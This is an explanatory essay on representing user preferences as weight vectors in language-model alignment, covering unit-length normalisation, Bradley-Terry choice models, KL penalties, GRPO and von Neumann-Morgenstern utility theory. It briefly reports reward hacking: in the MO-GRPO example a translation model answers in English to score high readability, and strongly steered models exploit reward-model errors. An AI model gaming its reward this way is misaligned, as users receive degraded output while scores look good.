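# What scaling user preferences to unit length loses about how strongly people want things

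## What the direction and the length of a preference vector say

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. For a language model, a program that writes a response to a prompt, most alignment methods start from human judgements of responses and compress them into one number per response. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into that number. People weigh these differently, and some want every detail where others want two sentences.

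Some researchers therefore describe each user by a vector with a separate weight for each attribute. Many then divide each vector by its length, so that every user's vector has length one. This keeps the ratios between the weights but discards the original length. That length may measure how strongly the user cares, depending on what kind of quantity utility is.

### Scores, weights and length

Every response first needs a score on each attribute. Human labellers rated about 37,000 responses in HelpSteer, a public dataset, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nobody can label every response a model might write, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained a second model to predict such ratings, using HelpSteer and a larger set of GPT-4 ratings. They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to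 100 and fitted the model by minimizing the squared error of its predictions. Given a prompt and a response, the model returns a list of attribute scores, written r.

A preference vector w holds one user's weights on the attributes. The user's utility for a response is the weighted sum w·r, found by multiplying each of the response's scores r by the matching weight and adding the results. Suppose the attributes are helpfulness and verbosity, and Ana has weights (4, −3) while Ben has (0.4, −0.3). Both like helpfulness and dislike verbosity. Response A scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, while the shorter response B scores 60 and 40. Ana's utility is 4×70 − 3×60 = 100 for A and 120 for B. Ben's utilities are 10 and 12. Both prefer B, Ana by 20 and Ben by 2.

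The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Dividing w by its length gives the direction, v, which is (0.8, −0.6) for both users. Under v, both prefer B by 4. Wang and colleagues use this same direction to illustrate Directional Preference Alignment, their method for steering a language model by unit vectors. The direction preserves how each user trades verbosity against helpfulness. Both would accept at most four more points of verbosity for three more points of helpfulness.

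Requiring weights to sum to one also discards the vector's length. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses weights that are never negative and always sum to one, so a user can state them as percentages ("80% harmless, 20% helpful"). If we score brevity instead of verbosity so that Ana's weights fit this scheme, she and Ben both get roughly 57% helpfulness and 43% brevity. With only two attributes, a unit vector can be described by its angle alone, which is how *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes users. Ana and Ben both have an angle of about −37 degrees.

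The direction depends on the scale of the scores. If verbosity ran from 0 to 10 while helpfulness still ran to 100, Ana's verbosity weight would have to be −30 to represent the same preferences, and her direction would change to about (0.13, −0.99). A weighted sum also assumes that the attributes contribute independently, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls a strong assumption. A user who minds length only when the answer is useless would violate it.

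Users can supply the weights themselves, or researchers can estimate them from past choices. The estimates are less reliable than the notation suggests. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) modelled each user's weights as a shared set plus a personal correction. They fitted both to PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who made each choice. The corrections did not reliably improve predictions of held-out choices on either dataset, and removing them changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same procedure did recover personal weights planted in artificial data, so it can find large differences between users, though it may miss small ones.

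### What each kind of utility permits

Utility is ordinal if its numbers only rank options. Any increasing function of an ordinal utility gives the same ranking, so Ana's 100 and 120 could just as well be 1 and 2. Cardinal utility also measures the sizes of differences, so we can compare how strongly Ana prefers B to A with how strongly she prefers C to A. Temperature is similar, since a gap of two degrees means the same anywhere on the scale, although the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. Likewise, multiplying a cardinal utility by any positive number and adding any constant loses no information.

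Neither definition mentions other people. Utility is interpersonally comparable if one can also judge that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts the possible assumptions by the rescalings that leave the information intact. These four matter here:

| Kind of utility | Rescaling that loses nothing | A statement it supports |
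|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function, which may differ between people | Ana prefers B to A |
| Cardinal, not comparable | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant, both of which may differ between people | Ana's gain from A to B is half her gain from A to C |
| Cardinal, comparable units | Multiply everyone by the same positive number; the added constants may differ | Ana's gain from A to B is ten times Ben's |
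| Cardinal, fully comparable | Multiply everyone by the same positive number and add the same constant | Ana is better off with B than Ben is |

Scaling to unit length divides Ana's utility by 5 and Ben's by 0.5. This loses no information if utility is cardinal but not comparable between people, because each person's utility can then be multiplied by a different positive number without changing what it represents. If the units are comparable, Ana's and Ben's utilities must be multiplied by the same number, so dividing them by different numbers loses how strong Ana's preferences are relative to Ben's.

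So the length of a vector measures strength only once something fixes the unit. Under the weaker assumption, (4, −3) and (0.4, −0.3) could describe the same person, just as measurements in centimetres and inches can describe the same table's length. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that the standard framework of social choice theory cannot separate a real change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale used to record it. Ana's and Ben's vectors are ambiguous in the same way. She may care ten times as much as he does, or her numbers may be in a unit one tenth the size.

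Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seemed to be no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, report a broad consensus among economists that comparing utilities between people requires a normative judgement from outside the preferences themselves. They propose calling utilities comparable when a common unit exists, such as a good that adds the same amount to everybody's utility with each extra unit, whatever else they have. This definition is precise, but it doesn't fully settle which unit to use. Several can qualify for the same group of people, and adding up utilities in one unit will generally rank the options differently from adding them up in another. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales every person's utilities to a common range, amounts to one choice of unit.

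### From choices to a trained model

Developers rarely observe utilities. They observe choices, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choice as partly random:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ))

Here u is the user's utility and τ, the choice temperature, sets how random the choices are. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the choice becomes more certain as the gap grows relative to τ. At τ = 10, Ana picks B over A about 88% of the time and Ben about 55% of the time. If both vectors are replaced by their common direction, the model predicts 60% for each, which is too low for Ana and too high for Ben. Choices can therefore carry some information about length, but only relative to τ. Ben with a temperature of 1 would choose exactly as Ana does with a temperature of 10. The formula also depends only on differences between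 utilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal an absolute level, however many there are.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, which estimates how people would judge a response, so that its scores make the annotators' choices probable. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Annotators often rate how much better one response is, on scales of up to eight points, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces these ratings to a chosen and a rejected response before training. The standard pipeline therefore discards one record of how strong a preference is before any preference vector is computed.

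A language model trained only to maximise reward can drift into text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers limit this drift with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence from the starting model, so a larger λ keeps the model closer to where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. At the optimum, the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt can be calculated from how much training has changed the probability of each. Developers can substitute that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

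Because of the penalty, the length of a preference vector affects the trained model. At the optimum, training multiplies the starting model's odds of writing B instead of A by exp((u(B) − u(A)) / λ). With λ = 10, the odds rise about 7.4-fold for Ana and 1.2-fold for Ben. With the shared direction, they rise about 1.5-fold for both. Setting λ to 2 for Ana and 20 for Ben would restore the original behaviour, so a separate penalty strength for each user could replace the missing length. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the general form of this point for linear utilities. Across all possible penalty strengths, two vectors with the same direction yield the same set of optimal models, and length only determines which model in that set is optimal at a given strength.

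### Four things called intensity

People use "how strongly someone wants something" for several different quantities, and scaling to unit length treats them differently.

The direction of a user's preference vector determines how much one attribute weighs against another for that user. Ana minds a point of verbosity three quarters as much as she values a point of helpfulness, and scaling her vector to unit length leaves that ratio unchanged.

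A user may also care more about one request than about another. Suppose Ana asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and later asks for names for a cat. A better answer matters far more to her on the first request. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that an alignment method needs cardinal information for trade-offs like this, because a reward gain of 5 on one prompt has to be worth exactly as much as five gains of 1 on others. Dividing w by its length preserves the relative size of Ana's gains, since it shrinks them by the same factor on both requests. But a single direction per user captures how much more one request matters only to the extent that the attribute scores reflect what is at stake. If labellers rate helpfulness by how well a response answers its prompt, a rise from 40 to 70 adds as much to w·r for the cat names as for the medicines,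 whatever the length of w.

The length of w, unlike its direction, can also show how much a user cares overall about the qualities of responses compared with other things she wants, such as a shorter wait or a lower bill. This requires giving one of those other things a fixed weight. If a minute of waiting has the same weight for Ana and Ben, Ana will wait ten times as long as Ben for the same improvement.

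Comparing how much different users care requires everything needed to measure one user's overall strength of preference, plus a unit shared across users. A system that has dropped the lengths therefore cannot make the comparison. Suppose a third user, Carla, likes detail and has weights (0.3, 0.4), and that one response must serve two people. Carla prefers A to B by 11. B wins by 9 when her utilities are added to Ana's, and A wins by 9 when they are added to Ben's. With all vectors scaled to unit length, A wins by 18 in both cases. If the original numbers shared a unit, Ana had more at stake than Carla, and the scaling overruled her. If they did not, the original sum gave no valid reason to choose B.

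In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted a vector to each participant in four datasets of human choices. The vectors differed mostly in magnitude for decisions about kidney allocation and the distribution of donated food, but in direction for trolley problems and Community Alignment's comparisons of language-model responses. This suggests that scaling vectors to unit length would lose less information for chatbots than for kidney allocation. However, magnitudes fitted to choices mix how strongly people want something with how consistently they choose, as the temperature in the Bradley–Terry formula shows. Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable predictive value in personal directions on Community Alignment, so some of the apparent disagreement there may be noise in the fitting.

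Magnitude may also be worth dropping on purpose, because people can exaggerate it. If a system adds up whatever vectors people report, Ben can write (40, −30) and easily outvote Carla. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate by reducing each report to a vote for one side of each decision. Scaling to unit length is a weaker safeguard, because it stops Ben from inflating his numbers but not from reporting a false direction. He could still narrowly beat Carla by reporting (−0.45, −0.89), which claims that he dislikes helpfulness.

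The length of a preference vector doesn't affect which finished response to a prompt is best for a single user, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number cannot change which one is highest. The length does matter for the penalty in training and the choice between Ana and Carla, because each weighs a user's utility against something measured on another scale. Whether it matters for a given alignment method therefore depends on which decisions the method makes.

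## A language model steered by a unit vector

In 2024 Wang and colleagues introduced Directional Preference Alignment so that one language model could serve users with different tastes, whereas ordinary RLHF trains a model toward a single compromise between them. The user's direction, such as (0.8, −0.6), goes into the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. The model should write whatever scores highest along that direction. The vector's length makes no difference to this method because of how it picks its training data, but length does affect other ways of training on the same scores.

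### Training on the best of sixteen

The reward model is a version of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with ten outputs. Five match the attributes in HelpSteer. The other five come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated the responses for honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, helpfulness and overall quality. Wang and colleagues reduced the ten outputs to two scores for the user. They averaged the UltraFeedback ratings, except overall quality, into a helpfulness score and took verbosity from HelpSteer.

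The training directions were drawn evenly by angle between (1, 0), which rewards only helpfulness, and (0.71, −0.71), which subtracts as much for a point of verbosity as it adds for a point of helpfulness. No direction rewarded verbosity. Helpful responses tend to be long, so a model trained for helpfulness becomes wordier even without a reward for verbosity.

Training ran for four rounds. No model could follow a direction before the first round, so Wang and colleagues generated that round's responses with SteerLM, an earlier method in which the user asks for particular ratings. They generated 80 responses per prompt across many combinations of ratings. In each later round, the previous round's model received each prompt with five different directions and wrote 16 responses for each. Of those 16, only the response with the highest weighted sum v·r became a training example, with its direction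 in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of an instruction-following Mistral-7B on these examples. About 15% of the data was original UltraFeedback responses, included to keep the model from forgetting older skills.

Wang and colleagues compared their model with SteerLM and with Zephyr-β, a DPO-trained Mistral-7B that was the best model of its size when released. On 2,000 held-out prompts, their model was more helpful than either at a given level of verbosity after the first round, and it improved with each further round. But the reward model that scored this test had also chosen the training data, which favoured the new method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with its own, the method still beat SteerLM but did only about as well as DPO. The researchers suggest that GPT-4-turbo and their reward model have different preferences.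 Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores now matter less than the representation.

The vector's length doesn't affect which response is selected, because multiplying the vector by any positive number multiplies all 16 weighted sums by that number, and the same response still has the highest sum. Ana and Ben would select the same response from any set of 16, with or without scaling.

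Length could still affect the model through the prompt, which gives the weights as text. Mao and colleagues, who adapted the original prompt, write the weights as whole numbers on a circle of radius 100, so 0.8 appears as 80. The vector's length in the prompt is therefore a convention, and a model trained on only one length has no examples from which to learn what a longer vector would mean.

The number of candidates has some of the effect that the vector's length might have had. If a model writes the better of two possible responses half the time, keeping the best of two candidates gives the better response 75% of the time, and keeping the best of 16 gives it almost always. A developer could draw more candidates for users who care more, but Directional Preference Alignment draws 16 for everybody.

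### What a KL penalty changes

Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. With one, training looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y) w·r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability the trained model gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. The quantity w·r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

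π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(w·r(y) / λ)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The vector now sits inside an exponential, so its length changes the probabilities. Suppose one response beats another by 1 along the user's direction, and λ = 1. The better response then appears this often:

| Length of w | If the starting model writes it 50% of the time | If the starting model writes it 1% of the time |
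|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |

A user with a vector of length 0.1 gets nearly the starting model. At length 3, the user's preferences mostly determine which of two equally likely responses the model gives, but they don't overcome a strong tendency of the starting model. If all users have vectors of length 1 and the same λ, they all get the behavior in the middle row.

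Only the ratio of a vector's length to λ matters, so a developer who picks λ for a set of unit vectors is in effect picking one length for all users.

Scaling Ben's vector to unit length loses useful information only if the original length measured how strongly he cares. If he really cares little about verbosity, he may be happy with the starting model's habits, and training on his unit vector changes the model more than he would want. If his numbers are small for some other reason, the original length would also have been a poor guide to how much to change the model.

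The contrast with best-of-16 selection does not depend on training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the two procedures on samples from a starting model. It takes 8,192 responses to each prompt and weights each by the exponential of its score divided by λ, which approximates the optimum under the penalty. Doubling the scores shifts those weights towards the highest-scoring responses but does not change which response best-of-16 selects.

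Some training algorithms remove the length of a user's preference vector even if it hasn't been scaled to unit length. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that multiplying all the rewards in such a group by a positive number leaves the result unchanged. Ana's vector (4, −3) is ten times Ben's (0.4, −0.3), so both produce the same learning signal from the same responses.

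GRPO also removes differences between prompts, which scaling a user's vector to unit length preserves. With two responses to each prompt, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether Ana asked about mixing medicines or naming a cat. In *ViRA*'s example with 12 responses, if 11 tie and one is worse by any amount, that one gets −3.32. A plainly wrong answer gets only −1 when half the answers in its group are right.

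GRPO also usually includes a KL penalty, but the exponential formula doesn't describe its outcome. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the penalty's effective weight depends on how spread out the rewards are. As a model concentrates on one response, the spread shrinks and the penalty has less effect.

### The units of the scores

Changing the units of a score can turn a user's preferences into a direction that the model never trained on. If a developer halves every verbosity score, the direction (0.8, −0.6) must become (0.8, −1.2) to express the same preferences. Dividing that by its length of 1.44 gives about (0.55, −0.83). This moves the angle from −37 to −56 degrees, outside the range that Wang and colleagues used in training. If the user keeps entering (0.8, −0.6), each point of helpfulness will offset about 2.7 of the old points of verbosity, up from 1.3.

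The change of units also alters how strongly a unit vector steers the model under a KL penalty. Response B scored 4 points higher than response A along (0.8, −0.6). If we halve the verbosity scores and adjust the unit vector to match, B's lead shrinks to 2.8. If the two responses start out equally likely and λ = 2, B's probability after steering falls from 88% to 80%, although neither the responses nor the user's preferences have changed.

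Keeping the original lengths would not fully solve this. Suppose another user, Dan, cares only about helpfulness and has weights (5, 0), so his vector is as long as Ana's. Halving the verbosity scores changes Ana's weights to (4, −6) and makes her vector 44% longer than Dan's. Her vector is still ten times as long as Ben's, because those two point in the same direction. When two users' vectors point in different directions, their relative lengths depend partly on how someone chose to score the attributes.

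Wang and colleagues gave every attribute the same range, but typical responses can still vary more on one attribute than another, and that can determine what a model learns. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. One Llama model began with nearly equal averages, 0.65 for accuracy and 0.67 for readability. Readability varied more between candidate translations, so it dominated the training signal. Average readability rose to 0.90 while accuracy fell to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned 0.99 for readability.

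To fix this, they divide each score by its own standard deviation within the group before adding the scores. This raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini chose the resulting translations over the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for translations from ordinary GRPO. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately before adding.

This remedy stops the arbitrary units of the scores from mattering, but it makes a user's stated trade-off depend on what else the model happened to write. The weights now apply to standard deviations, which differ from prompt to prompt. If the candidates for one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points in helpfulness and 20 in verbosity, then under (0.8, −0.6) a point of helpfulness offsets 2.7 points of verbosity. If another prompt's candidates have the same spread in helpfulness but are all about the same length,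 with a standard deviation of 2 in verbosity, a point of helpfulness offsets only 0.27 points.

### Why fix the length at all

A fixed length makes the system simpler to use and to train. With two attributes, the user has only one setting to adjust. The developer can sample preferences evenly from a bounded set, which would be impossible if vectors could have any length. This helps more when each preference needs its own model. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every set of weights that sums to one. Their bound on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of attributes minus one. They keep the penalty fixed, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a user whose weights are all ten times larger. Covering such users would require searching over another dimension.

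Wang and colleagues also point out that directions avoid a problem with SteerLM, whose users can request ratings that no response could achieve, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1 for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. A vector of any length avoids this problem if it states weights instead of targets, because some available response will always be best under those weights. Length has a different meaning when a system treats the vector as a target. *One Model for All* (2026) puts a preference vector in the prompt and trains the model to bring its reward scores close to that vector. Doubling the vector raises the target for every score, which may be impossible to reach.

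A fixed length also keeps users from inflating their weights, which can matter even when each person has a separate model. Under a KL penalty, a user who multiplies all the weights by ten gets a model that has moved much further from its starting point and is more likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Wang and colleagues warn that their method can amplify a reward model's flaws, and that a reward model that misses harmful content could lead the trained model to produce it. A developer therefore has a reason to limit the strength of steering even if users report their preferences honestly. A cap on length would do this while still letting people ask for weaker steering.

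### Later methods

A model may be unable to follow some directions even when they all have unit length. The original Directional Preference Alignment model was trained only on directions from 0 to −45 degrees. Mao and colleagues tested it on directions from 10 to 45 degrees, all of which represent a preference for more verbosity. Their method, Robust Preference Selection, takes five directions within 30 degrees of the requested one, generates a response for each, and keeps the response that scores best on the requested direction. They compared it with generating all five responses from the requested direction.

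With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method won 59% to 60% of comparisons on average across three datasets. On UltraFeedback, its win rate rose from 53.4% at 20 degrees to 69.1% at 45 degrees. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the rise on that dataset was smaller, from 53.6% to 57.6%. Human raters, who saw responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, preferred the method's responses 50.6% of the time at 20 degrees and 72.1% at 45 degrees. The method won only 52% to 53% of comparisons on average with the DPO-trained Zephyr-β, and 52% to 65% with an ordinary instruction-following model. The rising win rates for the original model suggest that it follows a direction less reliably the further that direction lies from its training data. Ranking finished responses along an unfamiliar direction still works if the reward model scores them accurately.

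Many methods from 2026 use weights that sum to one, including Kim and colleagues' portfolios and *Meta-Aligner* (2026). Lee and colleagues also use such weights to train a single model, concentrating on the preferences it currently performs worst on. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each of 11 preferences. Like scaling to unit length, making the weights sum to one fixes the length of each user's vector, but that length differs between users. Suppose one response scores one point higher than another on both helpfulness and brevity. With weights that sum to one, the improvement is worth 1 to every user. With unit vectors, it is worth 1 to someone who cares only about helpfulness and 1.41 to someone who cares equally about both. At λ = 1, and with the two responses equally likely at the start, the balanced user gets the better response 80%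 of the time under unit length and 73% of the time when weights sum to one. With ten equally weighted attributes and a one-point gain on each, the figures are 96% and 73%.

Both conventions therefore make an assumption about how strongly people want things. When weights must sum to one, a one-point gain on every attribute counts equally for everyone, while under unit length it counts more for people with broad interests. Kim and colleagues note that stated weights can also mislead a single user. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that a model trained with weights (0.75, 0.25) doesn't behave as intended. One possible reason is the shared penalty, since a large λ would keep the model close to its starting point whatever the ratio of the weights.

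In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to the weighted sum itself. Suppose the available responses score (90, 10), (10, 90) and (45, 45). Non-negative weights that sum to one never select the balanced response, because its weighted score is always 45 and one of the extremes always scores at least 50. Gu and colleagues instead draw a line from the ideal point, which has the highest score on every attribute, towards a compromise point set by the user's weights, and train on good responses near that line. The line's direction depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. On scales from 0 to 100, weights of (0.6, 0.4) give a line from (100, 100) towards (60, 40), whereas (0.3, 0.2) would give a different line, towards (30, 20). Their method therefore needs weights with a fixed sum, so that each ratio gives only one line.

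*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each user has weights that sum to one, but reintroduces a measure of strength during training. The system trains a set of specialised models in advance, then learns how to mix them from a new user's comparisons, without asking for the user's weights. The starting model's share is one minus the sum of the mixing weights, so it keeps 90% of its influence if those weights add up to 0.1 and none if they add up to 1. This sum, which has an upper limit, determines how far the system departs from its default for that user.

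Across five simulated users per task, this approach achieved on average 83% of the performance of a model trained for each user when tested on UltraFeedback, 88% on writing prompts for an image generator and 72% on sleep coaching. These figures do not separate the benefit of learning how strong each user's preferences are from the benefit of learning their direction. Chow and colleagues also fit the mixing weights with the Bradley–Terry model, so a larger total weight may only mean that a user chooses more consistently.

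## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries as a measure of one person's wanting

The length of a preference vector can record how strongly someone wants things only if the size of a utility difference is meaningful. Many economists of the early twentieth century doubted that it was, even for one person. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer by deriving numerical utilities from choices between lotteries. Their method fixes the relative sizes of one person's utility differences but leaves the unit arbitrary. Whether those differences measure strength of wanting is still in dispute.

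### Why choice seemed to reveal only an order

Most nineteenth-century economists treated utility as an amount of satisfaction. Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists argued that choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that they show only a ranking. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. No further choice among the three drinks can show which set is right, so the ordinalists concluded that the sizes of the gaps between utilities mean nothing.

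John Hicks and Roy Allen showed in 1934 that the theory of consumer demand does not need those sizes. They replaced marginal utility, the satisfaction from a little more of a good, with the rate at which a consumer would exchange one good for another. Suppose another loaf of bread adds 6 to someone's utility u and another slice of cheese adds 2, so she would give up three slices for a loaf. Replacing u with its cube multiplies both marginal utilities by 3u², so the rate is still three slices per loaf. The direction of a preference vector consists of exchange rates like this one. An ordinalist could therefore accept the direction of a user's vector but would find no information in its length.

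Ordinalism created a problem for decisions under risk. The standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between coffee and a coin toss for tea or milk. If the utilities of tea, coffee and milk are 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee. With utilities of 100, 0 and −8, it has an expected utility of 46, far higher than coffee's 0. Both sets of numbers give the same ranking, so under ordinalism they are equally correct, and the theory can't determine whether the toss is better than coffee.

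### Comparing differences

Pareto asked whether people can rank changes from one option to another as well as the options themselves. Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, traces the modern notion of cardinal utility to the debate that followed among ordinalists, which was liveliest between 1934 and 1938, though popular histories often place cardinal utility before the ordinalists.

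Oskar Lange and Franz Alt contributed to that debate with theories based on judgements of the form "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D". If f is a person's utility, this judgement means that f(A) − f(B) is larger than f(C) − f(D). People seem able to make such comparisons. *III. Utility Theory* recounts that the economist Lionel Robbins, an ordinalist, admitted that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings.

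With only a few options, such comparisons don't determine the numbers exactly. If the Munnings has utility 0 and the Rembrandt 1, Robbins's remark implies only that the Holbein is above 0.5, so it could be 0.6 or 0.9. A finer range of options narrows this down. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives an example with money. We assign utility 0 to gaining nothing and 1 to gaining $100, then find the amount at which the step up from $0 feels exactly as large as the remaining step to $100. If that amount is $40, it has utility 0.5. The amount that splits the step from $0 to $40 in the same way has utility 0.25, and further splits give the utilities of other amounts. Once we have chosen the numbers for $0 and $100, all the others follow, so utility is cardinal.

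One objection is that people don't choose between differences in utility. Lange granted that choices show only how people rank options, so evidence about differences has to come from what people report about themselves. Another objection, from Gerasimou (2020) in *Intensity-Efficient and Intensity-Positional Allocations*, is that cardinal utility assumes people have a superhuman ability to quantify their preferences. Gerasimou's own theory requires only comparisons such as whether someone prefers apples to berries more than pears to grapes, and leaves the resulting numbers partly indeterminate.

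### The lottery theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), needed no judgements about differences. They considered choices between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. Frank Ramsey had had a similar idea in 1926, but it attracted little notice. A modern version of their theorem starts from four axioms, which apply to any lotteries L, M and N:

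- Completeness: the person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, she prefers L to N, and likewise for indifference.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M, and another such gamble is worse than M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N in which N has the same probability, as long as that probability is below one.

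The axioms treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. A person's preferences satisfy all this if and only if some function u gives every outcome x a number such that she prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(x) u(x) > Σ M(x) u(x)

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the lotteries give to x. Any other function u′ that represents her preferences in this way must equal a·u + b, where a is a positive number and b is any constant.

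The proof also shows how to measure utility. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, and vary the chance of A until she is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. If she is indifferent when A has an 80% chance and C a 20% chance, then u(B) = 0.8×1 + 0.2×0 = 0.8. The step from C to B (0.8) is therefore four times the step from B to A (0.2). If she likes another option D so much that she is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of D or C, then 1 = 0.5×u(D), so u(D) = 2.

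This procedure gives each outcome an equivalent gamble between A and C. If a lottery's outcomes all fall in that range, we can use independence to replace each one with its equivalent gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single chance of A, which equals its expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance.

The same reasoning shows why the numbers are unique up to a multiplier and a constant. Any function u′ that represents her choices must satisfy u′(B) = 0.8×u′(A) + 0.2×u′(C). If we set u′(A) = 60 and u′(C) = 10, then u′(B) must be 50. The steps are now 40 and 10, but the larger is still four times the smaller.

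Continuity and independence can both be questioned. Continuity excludes anyone who thinks an outcome is so terrible that they wouldn't risk any chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. Fishburn describes continuity as more a concession to the real number system than a principle of rationality. Independence has a more intuitive defence, which is that if two gambles lead to N with the same probability, only the difference between L and M should matter.

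Yet many people violate independence in choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. They prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With u($0) = 0, the first choice requires 0.11×u($1 million) to be larger than 0.10×u($5 million), while the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function fits both, so we cannot derive consistent utilities from such a person's choices between lotteries.

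### One curve, two explanations

Even if someone satisfies the axioms, the theorem shows only that her choices can be described as if she were maximising the average of u. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the case for maximising expected utility also needs the premise that u is her true utility function.

The word "utility" obscured this gap, because economists had long used it for satisfaction. Fishburn reports that the confusion took about a decade to clear up. Daniel Ellsberg helped in 1954 by separating the old and new meanings of "measurable utility", which rest on different procedures. Suppose we want the amount whose utility is halfway between that of $0 and that of $100. In Lange's approach, it is the amount that splits the range into two equally desirable steps. In the lottery approach, it is the sure amount that is just as good as a coin toss between $0 and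 $100. Someone can answer $40 under the first approach and $25 under the second without contradicting herself.

Luce and Raiffa listed among the common misreadings of the theory the idea that a larger utility difference means a more strongly preferred change. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, also warned against confusing the lottery function with the older notion of riskless utility. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow squared the utility scale to show how little the theorem settles. In the example above, squaring leaves A at 1 and C at 0 but moves B to 0.64, so the step from C to B is 1.8 times the step from B to A. If we then describe the same person as maximising the average square root of the new numbers, every prediction about her choices stays the same. Lotteries alone therefore cannot show whether the first step matters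 to her four times as much as the second or only 1.8 times.

Two different traits can bend the utility curve in the same way. Suppose Eva and Finn are each indifferent between $100 for certain and a two-thirds chance of $200. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($200) = 1, then u($100) = 2/3 for both, so the first $100 adds twice as much utility as the second. Eva's curve bends because the second $100 gives her half as much satisfaction as the first. Finn gets equal satisfaction from each $100 but dislikes risk, so he wants better than even odds of $200 before he gives up a certain $100. If each further $100 adds half as much utility as the one before, both have the utility function u(m) = 1 − 2^(−m/100), up to scale, and they will make the same choice between any two money lotteries. But if asked whether they want the first $100 more than the second, Eva would say yes and Finn would say no.

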